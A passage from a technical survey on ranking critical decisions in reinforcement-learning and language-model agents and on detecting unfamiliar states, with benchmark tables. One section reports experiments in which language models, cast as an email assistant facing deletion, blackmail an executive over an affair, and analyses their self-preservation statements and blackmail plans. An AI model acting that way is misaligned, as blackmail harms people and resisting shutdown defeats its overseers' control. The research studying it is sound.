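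Their fidelity test is more informative. It takes the longest unbroken sequence of top-ranked steps, replaces the actions there with random ones, and measures how much the reward changes. The score is $\log p_d - \log p_l$, where $p_d$ is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change and $p_l$ is the sequence's share of the run. With natural logarithms, a change of half the maximum scores about 1.6 if the sequence is a tenth of the run and 0.9 if it is a fifth. StateMask scored highest in every task.

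They also used the rankings to choose the 10 per cent of steps at which to attack an agent. In Pong, attacks guided by StateMask cut the winning rate by 85 percentage points. Attacks guided by EDGE, which trains a separate model to predict the reward of recorded runs, cut it by 63 points. In StarCraft II, StateMask cut the winning rate by 83 points and the next-best method cut it by 77, a difference within the variation between repeated tests.

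Cheng and colleagues argue that value estimates make poor importance scores, but one of their comparisons is not a fair test of value gaps. Their "Value-max" method ranks a state by its own value, so it favours states with high expected return even if the choice of action makes no difference. Attacks based on it barely affected the Pong agent. Attacks based on LazyMDP, which uses the gap between the best action value and the average, lowered the agent's winning rate by 36 points. StateMask outperformed LazyMDP, but by a smaller margin than it outperformed Value-max.

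### Decisions that cancel out, and states the mask seldom meets

The mask is trained to avoid increases in reward as well as decreases. Replacing a bad decision by the policy with a better random action would raise the reward, so training favors keeping the bad decision. That decision can therefore count as important, whereas the corrected SBFL ranking puts it near the bottom.

But two changes can cancel out. If replacing a good decision lowers the total by 10 points and replacing a bad one raises it by 10, the mask can replace both without changing the total, and both will look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues mention this limitation and leave it for later work.

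The mask can score any state, including states absent from its training. Its random actions take the agent off its usual route, as mutant executions do, so it trains on some off-policy states. But a state that comes up once in 1,000 runs has almost no effect on the average reward, so training barely corrects the mask's output there, just as it barely corrects the original policy. The fidelity test wouldn't reveal such errors, because it disturbs only steps from recorded runs.

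*RICE* (2024) trains the mask with a bonus for each replacement instead of the more complicated method, and reports similar fidelity with much faster training. It then trains the agent further, using the important states as extra starting points. This broadens the agent's experience, but the mask picks those states from runs the agent has already made.

*MAGIC-MASK*, a 2025 method for multiple agents, criticises StateMask for its limited exploration and the computation it needs. It adds random exploration and lets agents share information about which states to mask. The extra exploration should bring more states into training, but a rare state would still need enough visits for its score to be reliable.

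*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) presents a method that testers can use when they have only recordings. It trains a network to predict the total reward from a video of a run, then uses a mask to find the states on which the prediction depends most. The method can't show what would happen in a state that nobody recorded. It may also pick out states that merely tend to occur in successful runs, since it doesn't try a different action there.

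### Sending an agent somewhere new

Frost and colleagues do not score states. They take an agent to unfamiliar ones and show people what it does next. Their procedure is simple:

1. Run the policy and pause at a random point.
2. Let a different, exploratory policy control the agent for a fixed number of steps.
3. Return control to the original policy for the rest of the run.
4. Show people a video that starts when the original policy takes over again.

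They call the new starting points counterfactual states. An exploratory policy can deliberately head for a distant room, which is far more efficient than waiting for scattered mutations to send the agent there. However, their environment was simple enough that they could hand-code the explorer to visit all reachable states equally often, and they did not test one that had to learn to explore.

The method can't cover states that are unreachable in the training environment. Frost and colleagues also expect it to help little if actions have different effects everywhere in the new environment. If the effects differ in only a few places, the videos may still show what the agent would do after leaving those places.

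The table compares these methods with SBFL.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the result means | Coverage of rarely visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant executions with SBFL | A simulator, a default action and a pass condition | How strongly the default action goes together with failure | Only those the runs reach, often with very few tests |
| Model-based ranking | A complete finite model and a safety requirement | How much the best achievable safety depends on the next action | Every state in the model |
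| HIGHLIGHTS and critical states | The network's action values or probabilities | How much the network's own estimates differ | Any state in principle, but least reliable where training was thin |
| True criticality | A simulator that can save and restore states | Reward lost after $n$ random actions | States on ordinary runs, or others if the tester restarts there |
| StateMask | A simulator and a way to run the policy | How likely the mask is to keep the policy's action | Any state, but with little training on rare ones |
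| Critical states from videos | Recorded runs and their rewards | How much a predicted reward depends on the state | Only states in the recordings |
| Counterfactual trajectories | A simulator and an exploratory policy | No score, only videos of what the agent does | Reachable states that the explorer finds |

### Do people learn anything from the videos?

Frost and colleagues tested their method with online workers, using a gridworld with four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten videos of an agent and then answered ten questions. Some participants saw ordinary runs chosen at random, while others saw runs containing critical states (where the policy was most certain of its action) or runs from counterfactual states.

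In one task, the agent had learned to succeed from one room but usually failed when it started in another. Participants saw it start in the second room and had to choose which of three videos showed what it did next. Each group had ten people.

| Videos shown beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% |
| Runs with critical states | 14.58% |
| Runs from counterfactual states | 36.38% |
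| Guessing | 33.3% |

The counterfactual videos worked significantly better than the others, but participants who saw them did little better than guessing. If we treat their 100 answers as independent, the 95 per cent interval for their accuracy runs from about 27 to 46 per cent, which is consistent with guessing. The other groups did far worse than guessing. They had seen the agent only where it was competent, so many of them probably chose the wrong answer that showed an agent that always succeeded.

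In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given starting point. They were right 63 per cent of the time after seeing random runs, 64 per cent after critical states and 69 per cent after counterfactual states, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75 per cent.

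Cheng and colleagues also ran a user study with 41 people, most of whom knew something about explaining reinforcement learning. When the agent was nearly optimal, 71 per cent preferred StateMask's choice of important steps to those of three other methods. For a weaker agent, 59 per cent did. But participants were asked which explanation best matched their intuition, and intuition can mislead. In Frost and colleagues' study, some participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation will probably do well everywhere.

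## Detecting unfamiliar states while a policy runs

A detector flags when a running agent enters a state it rarely visits. It gives each step an unfamiliarity score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This score is separate from an importance score, which estimates how much a decision matters and doesn't measure how unfamiliar the state is. Testers usually fit the detector to recordings of normal runs, so "unfamiliar" means unlike the states that the trained policy visits.

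An agent's observations can become unfamiliar because the environment has changed, because a sensor has failed, or because the agent has reached an unusual part of an environment that works as before, as happens in a mutant execution. Most benchmarks test changed environments and faulty sensors, so a detector that does well on them may not recognise the states that mutant executions reach.

### The main signals

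The simplest signal is the entropy of the policy's action choice, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy of a policy on the board is 0.11, using natural logarithms, if it gives its three moves probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent, and 1.10 if it gives them equal probabilities. Training tends to lower the entropy in states where one action is best, so high entropy may mean that the policy has had little practice in that state.

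But training doesn't control the entropy in states it never covers, and a network can assign 98 per cent probability to one action in such a state. High entropy can also be harmless. All three moves from the board's start square can lead to the goal, so a good policy may choose among them at random. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, its entropy is zero everywhere and is useless as a signal.

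The second signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different samples of the data. They should agree where the data were plentiful and differ elsewhere. If network $m$ predicts the next state as $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ and the average prediction is $\bar s_{t+1}$, the score is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

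Three predictions of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 give a score of 0.007, while predictions of 2, 4 and 9 give 8.7. However, similar networks can make the same mistake. If all three predict 4 in an unfamiliar state, the score is zero. The formula also doesn't use what happens next, so a floor that has become slippery but looks normal won't raise the score until the robot has slid somewhere unusual.

Other detectors measure how far a state lies from those in the recordings. The Mahalanobis distance does this for a list of features $x_t$, using their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together:

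$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$$

With one feature, the detector's score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the feature is a robot's sideways position, and the robot passes a pillar on the left in half its runs and on the right in the other half. The mean position is at the pillar, so the detector would give its lowest score to a place the robot never goes.

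Kernel density estimation avoids this problem. It puts a small bump of probability around every recorded state, adds the bumps to get a density $\hat p(x)$, and uses $-\log \hat p(x_t)$ as the score. The density is then low at the pillar, even though it is high beside it. But the estimate gets worse as the number of features grows. Both methods also miss a state that is normal in itself but occurs at the wrong time, such as a sensor reading that arrives ten steps late.

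Finally, a detector can learn to predict the next state and measure its error. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, draws several predictions from each of several networks and takes the squared distance from the true next state to the nearest one:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

This works well when the physics has changed, but it can miss an unfamiliar state where the usual rules still apply. For example, the straight-line policy never reaches the bottom of the fifth column, but a model that has learned how the board's three moves work will still predict the next square perfectly from there. This weakness matters a good deal for mutant executions because they always follow the environment's usual rules.

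The result also depends on which action the tester records. If the log contains the policy's choice but the agent took the default action, the model's prediction may be wrong even in a familiar state. The detector would then detect the substitution, which the tester already knows about. To test for unfamiliar states, the tester should give the model the action the agent took.

### How researchers measure detectors

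Suppose four normal steps have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four faulty steps have scores of 3.5, 5, 6 and 7.

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a normal one. Here the faulty step is higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5.
- The false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection is the share of normal steps that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps. Catching all four faulty steps in the example means flagging one of the four normal ones. Guessing gives a rate of about 95 per cent.
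- Delay is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm, at a threshold that the tester has set beforehand.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise its alarm very late, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold the tester chose.

Scores also tend to drift during a normal run, which can make a useless detector look good. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested a detector that measures how quickly similar runs move apart. On fault-free runs, its scores separated later steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The benchmark therefore compares each step after the start of a fault with the same step of a fault-free run that has the same random seed. On faulty runs, this matched-time comparison lowered the detector's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

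### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench applies eight detectors to nine faults. Its published results come from a single trained policy in LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs with each fault. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166. A severity setting $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 controls the size of each fault.

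The table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault. "Window statistics" means a detector that summarises the last few steps with statistics such as averages and slopes. A delay of 334 steps means the run ended without an alarm.

| Fault | What it does | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ times that of the reading itself | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
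| Sensor dropout | Sets each reading to zero with probability $0.8\sigma$ | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Broken correlations | Shuffles some readings over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Regime switch | Shifts readings by $2\sigma$ standard deviations and spreads them out | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Observation delay | Replaces readings with ones up to 10 steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
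| Stuck actuator | Repeats an action in place of the policy's choice, more often as $\sigma$ rises | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | Multiplies every change of state by $1+1.5\sigma$ | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Does the same, but only when the policy chooses the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Gradual drift | Increases the scaling over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

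The detectors found most corrupted readings almost immediately. Some faults, such as broken correlations, leave each reading plausible by itself. For example, shuffling the lander's heights keeps the same set of values but makes the height jump from step to step, and the window statistics detect these jumps.

These tests are in some ways easier and less realistic than a real sensor failure. Mittag and colleagues added the first five faults to recordings of finished runs, so the policy never reacted to the bad readings. In a real failure, the policy would act on them, and the lander might also end up somewhere unusual.

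PEDM had the highest AUROC over all nine faults, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal runs, and faulty steps often scored below it. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms. Window statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps.

Severe faults are also much easier to detect. As the severity of the scaled dynamics rose from 0.1 to 0.8, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.93 and its false-alarm rate fell from 70 to 17 per cent. A claim that a detector can find a certain fault therefore means little unless it includes the fault's size.

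### Predicting the previous state as well as the next

A badly predicted transition may be unusual, or it may just be hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these cases with two models. A forward model $q_f$ predicts the next state from the present one, and a reverse model $q_r$ works out the present state from the next. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel out when we subtract one log-probability from the other:

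$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

They call the method ACTI. Its statistic measures how much better the transition fits the forward model than the reverse one, and what counts as normal varies during a run. ACTI therefore compares it with the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same time step in normal runs:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

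If the normal value at step 200 is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then values of 3 and −1 both give a score of 4. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$, which reduces the effect of any single odd step.

This study is much broader than the lunar lander test. It covers 15 detectors in six environments, including Humanoid, Ant and a small version of Breakout, with ten policies in each. Mittag and colleagues set the severity levels by measuring how much each fault changed the runs, before they looked at any detector's results. The main results are averages over the four faults that met the study's criteria in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator.

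| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay (steps) | Time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 |
| ACTI without the action | 0.949 | 15% | 18 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 | 222 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 | 18,439 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 | 2.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53 | 0.04 |
| Density | 0.715 | 61% | 47 | 38 |

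Including the action raised the AUROC by only 0.010 (95 per cent interval 0.008 to 0.011) and triggered the alarm about six steps earlier. An earlier trial with one policy, which compared steps within the same run, had suggested a gain of 0.09. A small gain is expected because these policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information. In a mutant execution, the default action breaks this link, so including the action might help more, but the study did not test that.

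The reverse model had no demonstrated benefit. A version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and raised its alarm two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Most of the measured improvement came from simpler changes. At the middle severity level, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, and comparing each score with the normal value for its time step added 0.009.

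These short delays came with thresholds that allowed alarms on about 5 per cent of normal steps, or around 50 steps in a normal run of 1,000. A detector that flagged 5 per cent of steps at random would also raise its first alarm about 20 steps after a fault began, on average, though this comparison is rough because real false alarms tend to cluster. An agent that stopped at every alarm would often stop when nothing was wrong.

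### Earlier detectors and what replaced them

The first detectors for deep reinforcement learning used the agent's own networks. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) estimated the uncertainty of the network that predicts future reward. It compared ensembles against dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network and measuring how much its output varies. The ensembles were generally more reliable.

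A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), introduced the name UBOOD for this approach. Its ensembles reached F1 scores of up to 0.903, but dropout did not give usable results. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states that the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1.

UBOOD needs a network that estimates values. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed PEOC, which uses the policy's entropy instead. They trained agents on four levels of CoinRun and took unfamiliar states from newly generated levels. They tested the eight of 40 trained policies that earned the maximum reward. AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 across these policies, so for some of them entropy was hardly better than guessing.

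Copies of the same policies saved just after their first training update did better, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.78. PEOC's theory that training lowers entropy in familiar states doesn't easily explain this, because a policy has learned very little after one of 150 updates. Its entropy may have reflected differences in how the levels looked.

Later work paid more attention to how states change over time. According to Mittag and colleagues, Danesh and Fern (2021) built benchmarks for changed dynamics and tested networks that predict the next observation from a sequence of earlier ones. Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) introduced DEXTER, which calculates many statistics for each sensor over a short window and looks for unusual combinations. In the six-environment comparison, ACTI was more accurate than DEXTER and about 10,000 times faster.

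Forward prediction with smoothing and a separate normal range for each time step is therefore the strongest of these approaches on current evidence. But neither of the 2026 studies includes PEOC or UBOOD, so they don't show how much better the newer detectors are than those two.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of value networks to disagree in unfamiliar conditions. The networks learn accurate values from normal simulations, while an extra training term pushes their estimates away from the usual targets in simulations with altered mass, friction or noise. If the networks also disagree about recordings from the real robot, the policy stays in simulation for more training under a wider range of conditions.

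Danesh and colleagues tried this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, using ten recorded runs of a safe policy. Disagreement was above the threshold after training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, but fell below it after they widened the range to 3 kg. The robot then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo without failing, including with a 3 kg load. They did not run the rejected policy on the robot, so the trials don't show that rejecting it prevented a failure.

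In simulation, where the policies were run at every stage, reward rose as disagreement fell. However, each stage also had more training than the one before, which could explain both changes.

### Testing for unusual states in an unchanged environment

Of these tests, the stuck actuator is most like a mutant execution. The lander's physics stays the same and an action repeats, much as in a mutant execution whose default is to repeat the previous action. The affected states in a mutant execution are chosen at random, whereas the actuator fault can affect any step after it begins. OOD-RL-Bench therefore covers changed environments, bad sensors and, to some extent, unusual states in an unchanged environment.

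But the evaluation counts every step after the fault begins as faulty, even if the lander is still in a familiar state. If the repeated action happens to be the one the policy chose, the fault has changed nothing, yet a detector is penalised for not flagging the step. This may partly explain why even the best detector flagged half the normal steps when it caught 95 per cent of the faulty ones. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that the density detector responds to where the lander ends up and doesn't diagnose the actuator.

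The ACTI study also tested a detector for states that are unfamiliar but predictable. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of the state and action together from those in normal runs. Its AUROC was 0.862, and combining it with ACTI brought no improvement. But three of the four main faults corrupt recorded readings, so these results are weak evidence about the detector's value for mutant executions. PEOC's new CoinRun levels don't provide the missing evidence either, because no action could take an agent from its four training levels into a new one.

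A more direct test would label each abstract state by how often the policy visits it in normal runs. The tester could count these visits over many runs and then collect mutant executions. A good detector would give higher scores to states with few or no normal visits, whether or not the agent had just taken a default action. The tester could also add runs with faulty sensors or changed physics and report those results separately, to show whether one detector can handle both these runs and the mutant executions.

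### Combining unfamiliarity with importance

A state can be unfamiliar without being important, and important without being unfamiliar. For a self-driving car, the four combinations might look like this.

| | The choice of action matters little | The choice of action matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Choosing a position within the lane on an empty, straight road | Braking for a red light on the usual route |
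| **Unfamiliar** | Passing a parked carnival float on a wide, empty road | Meeting a cyclist on the wrong side of a blind bend |

Ordinary test runs include the red light many times. The carnival float might set off a detector, but an emergency stop there would be unnecessary and could cause an accident. The cyclist case most needs a test before the car goes on the road, or a fallback while it drives, such as slowing down and handing control to a simpler, more cautious program.

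A detector can also improve the ranking. The tester could use unfamiliarity scores for individual states to find abstract states that mix common and rare situations and need splitting.

It is safer to treat an unfamiliar state as possibly important until a direct test shows otherwise, although this means using the fallback more often. Multiplying the unfamiliarity and importance scores and acting only on the highest results would be a mistake, because importance scores are least reliable in unfamiliar states and an incorrect importance score of zero would cancel a correct alarm.

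*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines unfamiliarity with a rough sign of importance, which is that a human driver took over from a self-driving car. It searches the seconds before the takeover for unusual behaviour by other road users, but doesn't calculate importance scores.

1. A model that has learned from the policy's past driving predicts 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead.
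2. The program fits a density to these positions and checks where the road user really went. If the probability is below 0.01 per cent, it marks the movement as unfamiliar.
3. It traces each road user back from the takeover to the first unfamiliar movement. If it finds none, it treats the takeover as casual and discards the case.
4. Otherwise, it retrains the policy in a simulation of the case. Some episodes repeat the unusual movement, and in others the road user reacts to the car in a more ordinary way.

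The researchers recreated real takeovers from Beijing and Guangzhou in a simulator. In one scenario a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road, and in the other an overtaking car cuts in sharply. They trained on fewer than 5 per cent of the cases. They compared their method with replaying the recordings and with starting the unusual behaviour at a random moment.

| Training method | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
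|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Random starting moment | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| Starting moment from the detector | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

The random version collided less than plain replay but got stuck in 39 per cent of the crossing tests. Training from the detector's starting moments avoided most of this excessive caution, which is good evidence that those moments were useful.

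Zhou and colleagues also report that the detector correctly found nothing unusual in 92.5 per cent of 2,400 frames of normal driving. It correctly found no unusual behaviour by other road users in 94.7 per cent of 600 frames where the car had to stop for rubbish on the road. Both figures measure only how well the detector avoids false alarms, so one that never found anything would score 100 per cent on both. Zhou and colleagues give no corresponding rate for the dangerous cases it should detect.

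## Ranking the steps of language-model agents by changing them

A language model that works through a problem before answering is also a policy. The state is the question and everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next sentence. If the model can use tools, an action can also be a web search or a command, and the result becomes part of the state. To rank these steps, researchers change one, let the model continue, and check whether the outcome changes, much as Pouget and colleagues do to rank moves in a game.

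Restarting is easier than in most simulators, because the text is the complete state. A tester can copy the first 12 sentences of an answer and have the model continue from there as many times as needed. If the agent uses tools, the tester may also have to restore files or web pages.

Other parts of the method are harder to transfer. The text only grows, so no state occurs twice in a run, and two runs rarely share more than their opening sentences. To count anything across runs, a tester has to group sentences by meaning. There is also no obvious default action to substitute. Repeating the previous action would mean writing the same sentence again, and a random action would be a string of random words. The model would almost never produce either by itself, so we might learn little about the replaced sentence from what the model writes next.

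### Letting the model write the replacement

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Thought Anchors* by taking the replacement from the model itself. They mainly used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open model that reasons at length. They chose 10 maths problems that it solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect answer to each. To test a sentence $S_i$, they do the following.

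1. They cut the answer just before $S_i$ and have the model write the rest again 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence, $T_i$.
2. They discard continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, according to a program that measures similarity of meaning.
3. They also have the model continue 100 times from just after $S_i$.
4. They compare the final answers with and without the original sentence.

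The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers. If $p(a)$ is the share of runs that give answer $a$ without the sentence and $q(a)$ is the share with it, then

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose the model gets the answer right in 30 per cent of runs without the sentence and 90 per cent with it, and all its wrong answers are the same. The sentence's importance is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.1)$, or about 1.03. It would be zero if the sentence made no difference to these percentages. Importance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or did harm.

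The second step can leave very little data. If the model writes an equivalent sentence in 98 of the 100 continuations, only two runs remain for the comparison, the same shortage as for a rare state with two default runs. The method also takes a lot of computation. The answers averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in an answer of that length would take about 14,400 continuations.

### Plans matter more than calculations

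Sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty, including those where the model retracts an earlier step, had the highest average importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model plans to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer rises sharply.

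An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the planned calculation. Across all the answers, the older method ranked calculations highest. Resampling gives them low scores because the model will usually do the same calculation anyway once it has a plan. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the calculation is unnecessary for the answer.

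These results come mostly from 20 answers by one model. Bogdan and colleagues checked them by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how its predictions for later sentences changed. These changes correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 answers, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They warn that blocking attention makes the model process out-of-distribution information, which resampling avoids.

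### Ideas that come back

A model often repeats an idea after a tester removes it, just as some policies return to their usual route. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again from any later sentence that is similar to the removed one. They count how many rounds this takes before the idea stops reappearing, and calculate importance using only runs in which nothing similar appears after the point of removal.

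They tested four models in a fictional scenario where the model is an email assistant that a company plans to wipe, and it learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 answers that ended in blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, that is roughly the effect of changing the probability of one from 50 to 53 per cent. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher.

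The high scores for plans partly result from how the researchers selected the runs. A run without any sentence resembling "threaten to expose the affair" is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect removing the original sentence has. Discarding mutant executions with later mutations causes a similar bias. The result for self-preservation has better support, because inserting self-preservation statements also had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences the models.

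### Hand-written edits compared with resampled ones

The same study compares replacements written by the model with replacements taken from elsewhere. It calls an edit "off-policy" if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. Such an edit puts the model in an off-policy state in the sense used so far.

The researchers inserted sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the resampled version, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

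The table shows what happened right after the insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan. The whistleblowing scenario is similar to the blackmail one.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
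| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy edits, but it changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. The final outcomes differed much more. Some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail, while most off-policy edits barely changed how often the model chose it. Hand-written edits changed the immediate plan in 65 per cent of cases but had little effect on the outcome, so the model must often have returned to its original plan.

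If a hand-written expression of doubt has no effect, we can't conclude that doubt is unimportant in the model's own reasoning, because the sentence may not have fit the context. Sentences the model wrote in other contexts also did poorly, so sounding like the model isn't enough.

But the comparison may favour resampling. A hand-written sentence can be inserted anywhere, but a resampled one can be tested only where the model sometimes generates a sentence expressing doubt. The resampled tests could therefore come more often from points where the model was already close to changing course. The advantage also didn't hold in maths, where the model ignored hand-written sentences least often, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context.

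Text from another context can still have a strong effect if it fits the new one. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The researchers picked 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each one an answer that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first part of that answer. The more of the answer they included, the more often the model chose the hinted option. The increase was usually gradual, so ranking sentences individually could give each a low score even though together they changed the outcome.

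### Grouping sentences across runs

Macar and colleagues also tried a design that needs less compute and is closer to scoring abstract states. A small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They put different names on each CV, collected 500 answers for each version, and resampled once from every sentence in the answers instead of 100 times. They sorted the sentences for each CV into 32 groups by meaning. A group's score is the average change in the chance of an interview after the model writes one of its sentences.

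Changing a sentence shows whether it affects the decision or only reflects it. Nearly every run containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ends in a rejection, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the answer. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview raised the chance of a favourable answer by up to 7.5 percentage points. A mention that one candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

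Macar and colleagues say that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged rejection, and "So maybe he's too senior" did lower the candidate's chances for one CV. But "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised them for four of the eight CVs. The model may already have been leaning towards rejection, so a tentative "maybe" could be more favourable than what it would probably have written instead. A tester who merged all remarks about seniority would miss this difference.

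### Which agent caused the failure?

Some systems divide a task among several language-model agents, such as one that plans, one that searches the web and one that reads files. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called Who&When to test methods for finding the step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and the other, Magentic-One, was built by hand.

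They define a decisive error as a step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest if there are several. The definition assumes that the later steps are also corrected. It is therefore closer to the model-based ranking, which assumes the best possible decisions afterwards, than to a mutant execution, where the policy continues on its own.

Three experts applied the definition by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore the experts' informed judgements about what would have happened with a corrected step, which they did not test by rerunning the systems.

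Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the errors. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Guessing, scored the same way, would be right about 21 and 12 per cent of the time. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

### Applying fault localisation to repeated runs

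*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies SBFL to the same dataset. Its method, FAMAS, reruns each failed task 20 times without changing anything and relies on the natural variation between runs. A language model splits each log into steps, each made up of an agent, its action and the resulting state, and groups steps with the same meaning.

FAMAS starts from a formula called Kulczynski2. Here, "executed" means that the step occurred in the run:

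$$K = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}} + \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{ep}}\right)$$

Suppose that 15 of the 21 runs fail. A badly worded web search occurs in 12 failed runs and one successful run, which gives it a score of 0.86. A harmless planning step that occurs in every run also scores 0.86. Ge and colleagues therefore add terms for how often the step occurs:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,K_\lambda\,(1+\beta)(1+\gamma), \qquad \alpha = 1 + \log_{1/\lambda} f$$

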